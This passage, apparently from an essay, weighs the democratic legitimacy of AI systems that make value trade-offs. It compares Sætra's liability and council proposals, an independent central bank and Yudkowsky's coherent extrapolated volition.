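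Holding a system's producers liable, as Sætra suggests, is a reasonable way to deal with defects, but it does little when the system works as intended and people dislike its goals. For example, nobody can sue a company because its software gives too little weight to their mother's comfort if the contract specified that weight. Sætra's human council comes closer to addressing this problem, provided that voters can remove its members.

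These comparisons also count against some arrangements that don't involve AI. In Britain the government sets a target for inflation, and an independent central bank chooses the interest rates to meet it. Voters can't remove the bank's officials, and when the officials decide how quickly to bring inflation down, they also decide how many jobs to risk. Most people accept this because the government sets the target, the officials explain themselves in public, and parliament could change the law. An AI system with the same limits would be hard to reject on democratic grounds alone.

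It would be different if a parliament told a system to choose the targets as well. A patient who lets a program set her priorities gives up only her own say, but a majority of 51% would be giving up everyone's, including that of children who haven't voted yet. If the next parliament could easily reverse the decision, those children would still get a say. Under coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for all of humanity, they would get one only if the machine had predicted that they would want one.
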